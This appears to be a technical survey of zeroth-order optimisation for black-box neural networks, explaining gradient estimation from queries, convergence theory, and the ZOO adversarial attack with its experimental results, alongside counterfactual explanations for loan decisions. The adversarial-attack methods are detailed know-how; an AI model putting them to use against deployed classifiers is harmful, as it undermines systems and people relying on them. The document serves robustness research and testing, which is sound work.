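# Zeroth-order optimisation on black-box models: testing robustness and generating explanations by query

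## Searching for inputs when a model only answers queries

Zeroth-order optimisation is a family of methods for minimising a function using only its values at chosen points. First-order methods also use the function's gradient, or slope. Statisticians and engineers have used zeroth-order methods since the 1950s, often on systems too complicated to describe with equations. In the past decade, machine-learning researchers have applied them to deep neural networks whose internals they cannot see. They submit an input, read the answer, alter the input slightly and submit it again. Each input together with its answer is called a query.

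People run such searches to test a model's robustness or to explain its decisions. In a robustness test, they look for a tiny change to an input that makes the model err. To explain a decision, they look for a small change that would have reversed it, so that the person affected can learn what the decision depended on.

### What a classifier returns, and what a gradient adds

Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a score for each class. For a photograph, the numbers are the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. For a loan application, they might be an account balance or the months since the last credit inquiry. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) write the network as a function F that turns an image x of p numbers into K confidence scores between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. The class with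 the highest score is the model's decision. Inception-v3, a large image classifier, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, so its p is 268,203.

The gradient of a score is a list of p slopes, one per input value. Each slope is the rate at which the score would rise if that value alone increased slightly. The slopes show which pixels to brighten and which to darken to lower the score fastest.

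The owner of the weights (the numbers a network learns in training) can compute this list by backpropagation. The owner runs the image through the network once, keeps the intermediate results, and then works back from the output to the input with the chain rule of calculus. This yields all 268,203 slopes together and takes a small multiple of the computation needed for one run.

Without a model's weights, a researcher can still estimate its gradient one input value at a time, by querying the model with the value nudged up, querying again with it nudged down, and dividing the difference in the answers by the distance between the two points. Chen and colleagues calculated that one full gradient for Inception-v3 takes 536,406 queries, each of which can take tens of milliseconds on a single graphics processor. Even at ten milliseconds a query, one gradient would take about an hour and a half,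 and a targeted attack sometimes needs hundreds of gradient steps. Much of the technical work on black-box models aims to reduce the number of queries.

Even owning the model does not always help. A decision tree's output changes in jumps, so it has no useful slope to compute. Partly for this reason, Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019) used queries to explain random forests and boosted trees, which remain strong on tabular data, in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*.

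### Degrees of access

How much a tester can see varies, and the literature has several names for each level.

| Access | What the tester gets | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The weights, and so exact gradients | Open-box |
| Score | Confidence scores for some or all classes | Soft-label, score-based |
| Label-only | The chosen class and nothing else | Hard-label, decision-based |

Score access and label-only access are both forms of black-box access. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022) describes a single label as the least a model can return and still be useful. A label is also much harder to work with than scores, because a small change to the input usually leaves it unchanged, so the tester learns nothing about which direction to move the input.

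The table simplifies the boundaries between these categories. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "white-box" only when the attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the model itself, and "grey-box" for any partial combination of these. Chen and colleagues add a "no-box" case, in which the attacker may not query the target. For zeroth-order methods, the only distinction that matters much is whether the tester can compute gradients or must infer them from the model's answers.

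A model's owner can use white-box tests to measure how it performs against the best-informed adversary. Query-only tests more closely reflect an outsider's position because, as NIST points out, they need only the interface that a service already offers for normal use.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model misclassifies it. NIST traces the idea to work on spam filters in 2004 and credits the term to Szegedy and colleagues, who showed in 2013 that deep image classifiers had the same weakness. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns any wrong class. A targeted attack must produce a class chosen in advance, so every targeted success is also an untargeted success, but the reverse is rarely true.

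"Slightly" needs a number. Write δ for the change, with one entry for each input value. Two measures dominate:

- The L2 size is the ordinary Euclidean length: square every entry of δ, add the squares, take the root.
- The L∞ size is the largest single entry, ignoring its sign.

Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If an attacker shifts every value of a 299×299×3 image by 8, each entry of δ has magnitude 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. The L∞ size of δ is then about 0.031, and its L2 size is 8/255 times the square root of 268,203, or about 16.

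A different change to an image of the same dimensions turns 88 pixels from black to white and leaves the rest alone. This alters 264 values by 1 each, so the L2 size is again about 16, but the L∞ size is 1, the maximum possible. The first change is a faint grain over the whole picture, while the second is a white patch that anyone would notice. An attack result quoted in one measure therefore cannot be compared with a result quoted in the other.

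Two further measures matter more for explanations. L0 counts the entries that changed, and L1 adds up the sizes of the changes. All four measures approximate what people care about, which is whether the altered input still looks like, or means, the same thing. Chen and colleagues called the choice of measure an open question.

### The shared template

Both kinds of search fit one form:

> minimise loss(x₀ + δ) + λ · size(δ), with x₀ + δ inside a permitted set

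Here x₀ is the original input, and the tester computes the loss from the model's answer to a query at x₀ + δ. The number λ sets how heavily the objective penalises the size of the change δ. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) states the attack problem this way, with an L∞ limit on δ and every pixel confined to the range from 0 to 1. When λ is zero, only the L∞ limit restricts the size of the change. Chen and Liu list another variant that minimises only the size of the change, provided that the label changes. This variant suits label-only access because the tester can check that condition from a single label.

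When the tester can see the model's scores, the usual loss is a margin. Suppose a model gives "cat" 0.90 and the runner-up, "fox", 0.06. The margin is log 0.90 − log 0.06, about 2.7. If a small change to the picture moves the scores to 0.70 and 0.25, the margin falls to about 1.0, which shows progress even though the label is still "cat". The two classes tie when the margin reaches zero, and the label changes when it drops below zero. Chen and colleagues set a minimum value for the loss, so that the search gains nothing from increasing the wrong class's lead beyond a set amount. They found the logarithms essential, because a well-trained network often puts nearly all its confidence on one class, and the raw scores then hardly move. For a targeted attack, the tester swaps the terms and minimises the lead of the best other class over the target.

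The choice of penalty and permitted set then decides what comes out:

The attack minimises margin(x₀ + δ), where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 and x₀ + δ must be a valid image. The explanation minimises c · margin(x₀ + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², where x₀ + δ must be a possible loan application.

The second line simplifies a formula from Dhurandhar and colleagues. The weight c on the margin serves the same purpose as λ on the size, and the L1 term favours changing few features over many. Their full version also restricts the direction in which each feature may change and can reward realistic applications. It uses the same margin as *ZOO*, including the floor. Pin-Yu Chen is an author of both papers, which helps explain the overlap. The solver runs the same way in either case.

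When used to generate explanations, the search produces a counterfactual explanation, a small change to an input that would have changed the model's decision, which is given to someone as the reason for that decision. In their 2020 primer, Liu and colleagues describe Alice, an applicant rejected by a neural network trained on credit data. The search found that the network would approve her if her "consolidated risk markers" rose from 65 to 72, the average age of her accounts from 52 to 68 months, and the time since her last credit inquiry from two months to three. Alice could probably meet the last two conditions by waiting sixteen months without opening accounts or making inquiries, but it is unclear how she could meet the first. Liu and colleagues use her case as an illustration and do not test whether applicants understand such explanations or can act on them.

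### Three ways of using the answers

A tester with query access still has to decide what to do with the answers, and the methods divide into three groups.

One approach is to train a surrogate model. The tester submits inputs to the target, records the outputs, trains a model to imitate them, and then attacks that model with ordinary backpropagation. This works to the extent that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an input misclassified by one network is often misclassified by another. If the tester uses a ready-made model as the surrogate, preparing the attack requires no queries to the target. In 2017, Chen and colleagues, who were arguing for a rival method, objected that attacks lose strength when transferred and that the surrogate method they compared against had worked only on small networks.

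*ZOO* estimates gradients. The tester queries the model at points close together, estimates the gradient from the differences in its outputs, and feeds the estimate to an algorithm designed for real gradients. Every answer comes from the target model, so the method doesn't rely on transfer from another model.

Random search does not use a gradient. It proposes a random change, queries the model, and keeps the change only if the loss falls. NIST describes the Boundary Attack, a variant that needs only labels, as a random walk along the border between two classes that rejects failed steps. Chen and Liu judge gradient estimation more query-efficient than random search when only labels are available, even though it needs extra queries to find a slope in that setting.

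Writers differ on whether to call random search zeroth-order optimisation. It qualifies in the broad sense of the term because it uses only function values. In their primer, Liu and colleagues reserve the term for methods that estimate gradients, and group the others under derivative-free or gradient-free optimisation.

### From regression functions to neural networks

The mathematics is much older than the neural networks it is now used to test. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1952), in *Stochastic Estimation of the Maximum of a Regression Function*, gave a scheme for maximising an unknown function that can be observed at any point. It starts from an arbitrary point and produces a sequence that converges in probability to the function's maximum. Each step uses a finite difference, taking observations on either side of the current point and moving towards the higher one. With many variables, the standard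 version perturbs them one at a time, so the number of observations per step grows with the number of variables.

James Spall's simultaneous perturbation method, from 1987, shifts all the variables at once in a random direction and takes two measurements per step, however many variables there are. Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, claims that under reasonably general conditions the method matches the accuracy of finite differences in the same number of steps with p times fewer measurements, where p is the number of variables. In one of his examples, a system for locating buried objects from electrical readings taken near the surface, the method converged in about four minutes on a 180 MHz Pentium. He estimated that shifting one variable at a time would take six to seven hours.

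Attacks on neural networks began with full access to the model. In 2013, Szegedy's and Biggio's groups independently used exact gradients to construct adversarial examples. The *ZOO* attack of 2017 combined this approach with earlier work on zeroth-order optimisation. Chen and colleagues took a leading white-box attack, by Carlini and Wagner, and replaced the two parts that required access to the network's internals. They used a loss based on the output scores instead of an internal layer, and they replaced backpropagation with finite differences, applied to small batches of pixels rather than the whole image.

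In their 2020 primer, Liu and colleagues present robustness testing and explanation as two applications of zeroth-order optimisation, alongside unrelated uses such as choosing which sensors in a network to switch on. They recommend the method over older derivative-free solvers partly because it can handle more variables. COBYLA, a standard solver, accepts at most 65,536, about a quarter of the number in one input image for Inception-v3.

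Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, date the move towards larger problems to 2023, when researchers began using zeroth-order methods to fine-tune the weights of large models, because skipping backpropagation saves memory. They argue that searching over inputs is easy by comparison, because images and short token sequences have few enough variables that noisy gradient estimates and the large number of queries are barely noticeable. But the *ZOO* team had already found the naive method impractical at 268,203 variables. The ways they and others dealt with this depend on how the error of a gradient estimate grows with the number of variables.

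## Theory of estimating a gradient from queries

Most methods since *ZOO* change every input value at once, along a random direction, instead of one value at a time. They use far fewer queries per step but get a much rougher estimate of the gradient. The estimate's error depends mainly on the number of input values, usually written d.

### Differences between answers

Write f(x) for the loss that a tester computes from the model's answer to the input x. The tester picks a direction u, moves a short way along it and queries again. The quotient

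> [f(x + μu) − f(x)] / μ

approximates the slope of f along u. That slope equals the inner product of u with the gradient ∇f(x): multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. When u has length 1, μ is the distance between the two queried points. It is called the smoothing radius, for a reason that comes out below.

The quotient is accurate only if the gradient changes gradually. Theorists usually assume that f is L-smooth, meaning that the gradient changes between any two points by at most L times the distance between them. Under that assumption, Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021) bound the quotient's error by Lμ/2 in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*.

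The coordinate-wise estimate applies the quotient to each input value in turn. It takes d + 1 queries, or 268,204 for Inception-v3. Its squared error, summed over all d entries, is at most dL²μ²/4, so the estimate is nearly exact when μ is small. The two-sided version that *ZOO* used takes almost twice as many queries but cancels the error due to constant curvature.

The two-point estimate uses one random direction and multiplies the quotient by that direction:

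> ĝ = φ · [f(x + μu) − f(x)] / μ · u

The scale factor φ is 1 if the entries of u are independent standard normals, and d if u is drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. For small μ, the estimate is close to φ(∇f·u)u. Over many random draws, the product of two different entries of u averages zero, and φ times the square of any one entry averages 1, so φ(∇f·u)u averages to ∇f.

Averaging over q directions gives a steadier result for q + 1 queries, since all the differences share the same f(x):

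> ĝ = φ/(qμ) · Σ [f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)] uᵢ

In their 2020 primer, Liu and colleagues omit the division by q from this formula, although the error bound they give applies to the average. This multiplies the estimate by q without changing its direction, so a tester who tunes the step size by hand might never notice.

For example, let f = 3x₁ − 4x₂, whose gradient is (3, −4) everywhere. Suppose we estimate it at the origin with μ = 0.1 and φ = 1. Along u = (1, 0.5), the second query is at (0.1, 0.05) and returns 0.1, so the quotient is 1 and the estimate is (1, 0.5). Its second entry has the wrong sign, and it is about 80 degrees away from the gradient. Along u = (−0.5, 1), the second query returns −0.55, so the quotient is −5.5 and the estimate is (2.75, −5.5). The average of the two estimates is (1.875, −2.5), which is 0.625 times the gradient.

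The direction is correct because the two test directions are at right angles, have the same length and together span the plane. The length is wrong because no step in the recipe sets it. If the second direction had been (1, 0), the average would have been (2, 0.25), and its direction would have been off by about 60 degrees.

Even the poor first estimate was somewhat useful, because the inner product of (∇f·u)u with the gradient is (∇f·u)², which is never negative. So with exact answers and a small μ, a short step against a two-point estimate almost never raises the loss.

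### The smoothed function, and why the second query helps

There is also a one-point estimate, which drops the subtraction altogether:

> ĝ = (φ/μ) · f(x + μu) · u

The one-point estimator works without taking a difference between function values because, like the other random estimators, it is unbiased, meaning correct on average, for the gradient of a smoothed function f_μ. The value of f_μ at x is the average of f over random points around x. These points fill a ball of radius μ if the directions come from the unit sphere, and follow a Gaussian distribution centred on x if the directions are Gaussian.

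The claim is easy to check in one dimension. The smoothed function averages f over the interval from x − μ to x + μ, so its slope is [f(x + μ) − f(x − μ)]/(2μ). The only directions u of length 1 are +1 and −1, which are equally likely. They give the one-point estimates f(x + μ)/μ and −f(x − μ)/μ, whose mean is this slope. The two-point form also subtracts f(x)u/μ, which averages zero, so it has the same mean.

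The two forms therefore have the same mean, but their spread is very different. Suppose f(x) = 100 + 3x, with x = 0 and μ = 0.01. The one-point estimate is 10,003 if u = +1 and −9,997 if u = −1. These average to the true slope, 3, but each is off by 10,000, and the error grows as μ shrinks. The two-point estimate is 3 for both values of u, because subtracting f(x) removes the constant 100, which carries no information about the slope.

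In many dimensions the two-point estimate has a spread of its own, because one random direction captures little of the gradient. For a linear function and q independent directions from the unit sphere, the average squared error works out at (d − 1)/q times the squared length of the gradient. For L-smooth functions, the bound that Liu and colleagues report becomes, with the same directions,

> O(d/q) · ‖∇f‖² + O(μ²d²/q) + O(μ²)

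where O(·) hides constants. The first term comes from the randomness of the directions and remains however small μ is. The last is the gap between f_μ and f, and extra directions do nothing to reduce it. For Inception-v3 with 50 directions, the linear formula gives an error about 73 times as long as the gradient itself.

### The cost of dimension

The direction of a gradient estimate matters more than its length, because a tester can correct for an estimate that is too long by taking a shorter step. Cheng and colleagues measure direction by the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient, which is 1 for perfect alignment and 0 for a right angle. If f is L-smooth and convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), the expected decrease they can guarantee per step is proportional to this number. They also prove that, once a tester has measured the slopes along q directions,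 the best estimate is the projection of the gradient onto the space those directions span.

When the q directions are random and mutually orthogonal, the expected squared cosine is exactly q/d. A full set of d orthogonal directions of length 1 would capture all of the gradient's squared length. By symmetry each direction captures 1/d of it on average, so q of them capture q/d. For 50 directions:

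| Input | d | Expected squared cosine | Typical angle to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299×299 colour image | 268,203 | 0.00019 | 89.2° |
| 32×32 colour image | 3,072 | 0.016 | 82.7° |

On the larger image, the estimate is almost at right angles to the direction the tester wants.

Using more queries per step does not avoid this. In the convex case, Cheng and colleagues show that the error after T steps is at most a constant times d/(qT). Doubling q halves the number of steps needed but doubles the queries in each, so the bound on total queries is the same for any q. Combining the answers more cleverly does not help much either. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, treat each quotient as one linear equation about the unknown gradient. They prove that the averaged Gaussian estimate nearly coincides with the least-squares solution, which is the best available when the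 tester knows nothing else about the gradient.

If only a few of the gradient's d entries differ from zero, Liu and colleagues report that some algorithms need a number of queries that grows only with a power of log d. *Fully Adaptive Zeroth-Order Method for Minimizing Functions with Compressible Gradients* (2025) studies a related structure, compressibility, without which its method's guarantee returns to a number of queries proportional to d. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) reports that test directions aligned with the gradient beat uniform and Gaussian directions when the gradient is extremely sparse or the tester already knows it. Neither condition fits image attacks well. Ilyas and colleagues considered methods for sparse signals but rejected them because, as far as they knew, the gradients of a classifier's loss are not sparse.

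They also found that gradients at successive steps of an attack had a cosine of about 0.9 with each other, and that neighbouring pixels tended to have similar slopes. A guess at the gradient's direction, from the previous step or from a surrogate model, can be as informative as thousands of random queries. If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of only 0.1 with the target's, one extra query along it captures 0.01 of the target gradient's squared length. Random directions would need about 2,700 queries to match that on a 299×299 image. Cheng and colleagues prove that adding such a guess to the random directions never lowers the expected alignment below q/d, so a useless guess only wastes one query per step.

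### Convergence rates and a lower bound

A convergence rate describes how an error measure shrinks as the number of steps T grows. Attack losses on neural networks are not convex, so the theory usually bounds the squared length of the gradient, averaged over the steps, and does not guarantee that the method finds the lowest point. Where the gradient is close to zero, small changes to the input make little difference to the loss.

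Zeroth-order algorithms differ in how they use the gradient estimate. Zeroth-order gradient descent (ZO-GD) steps directly against it. Sign descent (ZO-signSGD) keeps only the sign of each entry, so one very inaccurate entry cannot dominate the step. *ZO-AdaMM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) adapts the adaptive momentum methods widely used to train neural networks. Its algorithm, of the same name, keeps a running average of past estimates, which smooths out some of the noise, and a running average of their squares. Each step goes against the first average, with each entry divided by the square root of the largest value its second average has reached. Input values with erratic slopes therefore get smaller steps.

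| Method | Rate, ignoring constants and logarithms | Quantity bounded |
|---|---|---|
| ZO-GD | d/T | Squared gradient length |
| ZO-signSGD | √(d/T) + √(d/q) | Gradient length, not squared |
| ZO-AdaMM | d/√T + d²/T | Squared gradient length |

All three rates are for smooth, non-convex functions with no limit on the size of the change. The rates for ZO-signSGD and ZO-AdaMM also require the function itself to be Lipschitz, meaning its value changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. The rate for ZO-GD assumes that each step uses all the data, which adds no work when the loss concerns a single image. ZO-AdaMM's rate allows for random sampling of the data, which partly explains why it looks so much worse.

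The second term for ZO-signSGD does not contain T, so however long the method runs, it is guaranteed to converge only to a neighbourhood of a solution. This neighbourhood shrinks only if each step uses more directions. Published accounts differ on its size. The table follows Liu and colleagues, while the *ZO-AdaMM* paper gives √(d/b) + d/√(bq), where b is the number of data samples per step.

Attacks limit how far the input may change, so a method has to bring the input back inside the limit after each step. Chen and colleagues show that moving to the nearest permitted point can leave the search stuck. Their example minimises −2x₁ − x₂ subject to |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1, starting from (0.5, 0.5). A sign step adds the same amount to both variables, and moving to the nearest permitted point takes it off again. The search never leaves its starting point, although (1, 0) is permitted and has a lower value.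 They fix this by measuring distance with the same entry-by-entry weights that scale the step. The choice of distance matters for limits such as L1 and L2, which restrict the pixels jointly. For an L∞ limit, which restricts each pixel separately, both distances give the same point and the problem does not arise. Their convergence proof for the constrained, non-convex case leaves out momentum, so it does not cover the full algorithm.

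Attacks can succeed in far fewer steps than these rates, read literally, would require. Ignoring constants, d/√T falls below 1 for Inception-v3 only after about 72 billion steps. Chen and colleagues ran ZO-AdaMM for 40,000 steps and found a single perturbation that fooled the network on 84% of 100 images. The rates are also a poor guide to choosing a method. ZO-AdaMM's rate worsens faster with d than that of plain stochastic descent, but ZO-AdaMM reduced the attack loss faster in the experiments.

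*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) studies convex functions that are averages over random data. At each step the algorithm receives one random data point and may evaluate the loss on it at two inputs. Getting within ε of the minimum in d dimensions takes on the order of 1/ε² steps with true gradients and d/ε² steps with two evaluations, and no two-evaluation method can improve on d/ε² by more than a constant factor. With a single noisy evaluation per step, it takes at least on the order of d²/ε² steps. For ε = 0.1 and an Inception-sized input, ignoring constant factors, that means 100 steps with true gradients and 27 million with two evaluations.

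This result doesn't set a minimum number of queries for attacking one image. The hard cases in the proof are linear functions whose slopes change at random from one data point to the next. When a tester queries a fixed network about a fixed image, repeating a query normally returns the same answer, and if the loss were linear, d + 1 queries would determine its gradient exactly. The lower bound also applies to the number of queries needed to get close to a minimum, which an attack seldom needs to do.

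### Why rough estimates are enough for an attack

An untargeted attack can stop as soon as the margin drops below zero, while the gradient is still large and the loss is well above its minimum.

Ilyas and colleagues tested how accurate a gradient estimate must be for an attack to succeed. They attacked 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with one step that shifts every pixel value by 0.05 in the direction given by the sign of its slope. They set a random 20% of the signs correctly and the rest at random, so about 60% of all signs were right. The model misclassified more than 60% of the images.

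The result makes sense if the loss is roughly linear over such a short distance. If every sign is correct, the loss changes by 0.05 times the sum of the absolute slopes. If 60% are correct and 40% are wrong, the expected change is a fifth of that. The sum runs over hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so a fifth of it is often enough.

However, the experiment used the true gradient to set the signs, whereas a tester with only queries has to estimate them. If the gradient's entries were normally distributed, 60% sign agreement would correspond to a squared cosine of about 0.095. By the q/d rule, reaching that takes around 25,600 random directions on a 299×299 image, so tolerance for wrong signs doesn't by itself keep the number of queries low.

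Searching in fewer dimensions can reduce the number of queries needed. Suppose the tester considers only coarse patterns described by 3,072 numbers and enlarges them to the full image. Fifty directions then capture 1.6% of the part of the gradient that lies in those patterns, instead of 0.019% of the whole. The coarse search is more efficient if the patterns hold more than about 1.1% of the gradient's squared length, which is plausible because neighbouring pixels are similar. Attack designers use several versions of this idea. Cheng and colleagues object that a restricted search can no longer converge to the true optimum, which may not matter to an attacker who needs only one misclassified image but does matter to someone who wants the smallest possible change.

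### Choosing the smoothing radius

In theory a smaller μ is always better, because the error of the quotient shrinks in proportion to it. That holds only if the answers are exact. Suppose each answer can be off by as much as Δ. The difference between two answers can then be off by 2Δ, and dividing by μ magnifies the error to 2Δ/μ. Along one direction of length 1, the worst total error is

> Lμ/2 + 2Δ/μ

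which is smallest at μ = 2√(Δ/L). If a service rounds its scores to four decimal places and the tester uses a score directly as the loss, Δ is 0.00005. With L = 1, the best radius is about 0.014 and the worst-case error is also about 0.014. With a radius of 0.0001, rounding alone could contribute an error of 1. For a full gradient estimate the problem grows with dimension: the bias bound in *Accelerated zero-order SGD under high-order smoothness and overparameterized regime* (2024) contains a term dΔ/μ.

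Rounding the input can be worse. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039. If a tester adds 0.0001 to one pixel value and saves the file, the value rounds back to what it was. The model then receives the same image twice, so the difference between its outputs is zero, and so is the estimated slope, whatever the true slope is. A tester who runs the model locally can avoid this by feeding it unrounded numbers, but one who has to upload image files can't.

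The radii used in convergence proofs are too small to meet this limit. The proof for ZO-GD sets μ on the order of 1/√(dT). For an Inception-sized image and 10,000 steps, that is about 0.00002 per pixel value, or about 1/200 of one 8-bit step. Random directions in which each entry is +1 or −1, one of the choices that Duchi and colleagues analyse, avoid this problem. With μ = 1/255, every pixel value moves by exactly one step, and the file stores the change accurately except where a value is already at 0 or 255. However, the bias is larger because the two queried images are now about 2 apart in L2 distance.

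The same μ can also represent different distances in different papers. A Gaussian direction in 268,203 dimensions has a length of about 518, so μ moves the image about 518 times as far as it would along a direction of length 1. *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) reports that the two kinds of direction have equivalent errors once μ is rescaled to account for the difference in length.

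The best estimator for noisy queries depends on the kind of noise. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) worked out in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* how many samples and what radius each estimator needs for a descent method to make reliable progress on a noisy function. The random estimators meet the conditions for this progress only with a certain probability at each step. *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* builds on the same techniques but lets the noise depend on the point queried. It reaches different conclusions, and its experiments favour random directions over coordinate-wise ones.

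### Policy optimisation with a single step

In the example of 100 + 3x, the second query helped because subtracting f(x) removed a large constant. Reinforcement learning has used the same trick for decades. In this setting, a program chooses actions at random according to a policy, receives a reward, and adjusts the policy to make rewarding actions more likely. The REINFORCE algorithm, published in 1992, estimates the gradient of the expected reward, and its users subtract a "baseline" from each reward to reduce the estimate's variance.

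Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, prove that the match is exact for Gaussian directions. Treat the queried point z = x + μu as the action and −f(z) as the reward. The expected loss under this policy is f_μ(x), the smoothed function. REINFORCE estimates its gradient as

> (z − x)/μ² · [f(z) − baseline]

Since z − x = μu, a baseline of f(x) gives the two-point estimate, and a baseline of zero gives the one-point estimate. The estimate has the same mean for any baseline that does not depend on the random draw.

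Their method, ZoAR, instead uses the average of recent answers as the baseline, which they prove is close to the variance-minimising value. It also includes answers from earlier steps in the current estimate. These require no new queries, but they describe the function around points the search has already left. Reusing them lowers the variance but adds a bias that grows as the search moves faster or keeps a longer history.

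In an attack on a small network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, ZoAR needed 1,100 iterations on average to find an adversarial example. The ordinary two-point method needed 6,530, a 5.92-fold difference. Both used ZO-AdaMM's update rule. With a newer rule, R-AdaZO, the ordinary method needed only 2,330 iterations and ZoAR 856, a 2.72-fold difference. Much of the 5.92-fold difference therefore comes from how slow the ordinary method is with ZO-AdaMM's rule. The averages cover five runs on one network, and MNIST images have only 784 pixels. The comparison also counts iterations rather than queries, so the same ratios apply to queries only if every method uses the same number per iteration. The experiment gives little reason to expect a gain on this scale for a large image classifier, although one is possible.

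### Networks with kinks

Most of these guarantees assume an L-smooth loss, which many networks don't have. The ReLU unit, a common building block, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network made of such units is smooth within regions and has a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. The margin loss adds more kinks where the runner-up class changes.

A difference taken across a kink mixes the slopes on either side. For f(x) = max(0, x) at x = −μ/2, the true slope is 0 and the two-point estimate is 0.5, however small μ is. Whether this error undermines an attack depends on how close the kinks lie to the queried points and how sharply the slope changes there, which general theorems cannot determine for a particular network.

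Random smoothing partly solves this problem, since f_μ has a gradient even where f has none. For convex functions, Duchi and colleagues add a second random shift, which makes a query unlikely to land near a kink, and lose at most a factor of √log d in accuracy. Without convexity, theorists have had to use a weaker goal, a (δ, ε)-stationary point, where some weighted average of the gradients within distance δ has length at most ε. For example, |x| meets this condition at x = 0.01 for any δ above 0.01, because slopes of −1 and +1 both occur within that distance and average to zero with equal weights.

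*Gradient-Free Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2022) notes that the number of queries needed to find such a point must depend on d for any method without gradients. The best guarantee at the time grew as d^(3/2), according to *Faster Gradient-Free Algorithms for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization* (2023). In *An Algorithm with Optimal Dimension-Dependence for Zero-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization*, Kornowski and Shamir (2023) reduced this to d/(δε³), which is the best possible rate even for smooth functions. These guarantees assume noise with bounded variance, and *Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) describes the case of frequent extreme errors as unstudied.

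For robustness testing, the larger difficulty is that a stationary point need not be an adversarial example. These theorems bound the length of a gradient, or of an average of gradients, but do not determine the sign of the margin. A search can converge, as the theory predicts, to an image that the network still classifies correctly, even when an adversarial example exists elsewhere within the permitted limit.

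## Attack experiments with confidence scores

Experiments are needed to measure how often a search finds an adversarial example and how many queries it uses, because the convergence theorems do not predict either. These experiments are mostly on image classifiers that return a score for every class. *ZOO* is the usual baseline, and several later attacks also use its objective.

### How ZOO works

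ZOO adapts a white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner, which minimises

> ‖x − x₀‖₂² + c · loss(x), with every value of x between 0 and 1

Here x₀ is the original image and the loss is the margin, which stops falling once the attack has succeeded. Carlini and Wagner computed the margin from the network's logits, the raw class values that its last layer turns into scores. An outsider sees only the scores, so ZOO uses their logarithms. Each score is the exponential of its logit divided by a sum over all classes, so subtracting one log score from another cancels the sum and leaves the difference between the two logits. If the model returns unrounded scores, ZOO therefore minimises the same function as Carlini and Wagner's attack.

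The weight c sets how much distortion the attack allows in order to lower the margin. On small images, Chen and colleagues searched for the best c in up to nine rounds, rerunning the optimisation each time. On ImageNet, they fixed c at 10 because repeated runs would have taken too long.

ZOO estimates each slope by querying the model twice, once with a single pixel value raised by 0.0001 and once with it lowered by the same amount. Saving the image as an 8-bit file would erase a change this small, so the published attack needs an interface that accepts unrounded numbers. With one more query, on the unchanged image, ZOO can also estimate the curvature for every pixel value tested. Chen and colleagues used the curvature in a version based on Newton's method, which divides each slope by its curvature, but this version was usually slower and left more distortion than their main one.

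The main version of ZOO uses Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks. Like ZO-AdaMM, Adam adapts the step for each pixel value to its past slope estimates. Each iteration picks 128 values at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, and updates only those values.

Estimating the full gradient for a 299×299 colour image takes 536,406 queries, so a hundred steps would take about 54 million. ZOO can make 2,095 partial updates with the queries needed for one full gradient, but it would need about that many updates to cover every pixel value once.

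ZOO therefore optimises a coarse pattern of 32×32×3 numbers, which it enlarges to 299×299 by interpolation and adds to the full-resolution photograph. It can visit all 3,072 numbers in 24 iterations. But there may be no pattern this coarse that produces an adversarial example. For difficult images, ZOO switches to a pattern of 64×64×3 numbers and later to one of 128×128×3, starting each time from the pattern it has already found.

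In the larger spaces, ZOO also switches from choosing pixel values evenly to importance sampling. It divides the image into 8×8 regions, finds the largest change so far in each, and samples more often where the changes are large. This concentrates the queries around the main object and away from the corners.

### ZOO against white-box and surrogate attacks

Chen and colleagues first tested ZOO on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. These images are small enough to attack at full resolution. The researchers ran 200 untargeted attacks on each set, then took 100 images from each and tried to make the model misclassify every image as each of the nine other classes.

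| Attack | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box (Carlini–Wagner) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ZOO with Adam | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Surrogate, Carlini–Wagner | 33.3% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 5.3% |
| Surrogate, one gradient-sign step | 40.6% | 7.5% | 76.1% | 11.5% |

ZOO also nearly matched the white-box attack in distortion. Its targeted CIFAR-10 examples had a mean L2 distortion of 0.399, compared with 0.380 for the white-box attack. However, each attack took about four minutes instead of ten seconds.

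The surrogate results are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues gave the surrogate the same architecture as the target, which a real outsider might not be able to do. But they started its training from only 150 images, which they expanded with synthetic inputs. The comparison shows that ZOO beats a surrogate built from very little data. The single gradient-sign step reached 76.1%, but it could change every pixel value by 0.4, far more than the other attacks did.

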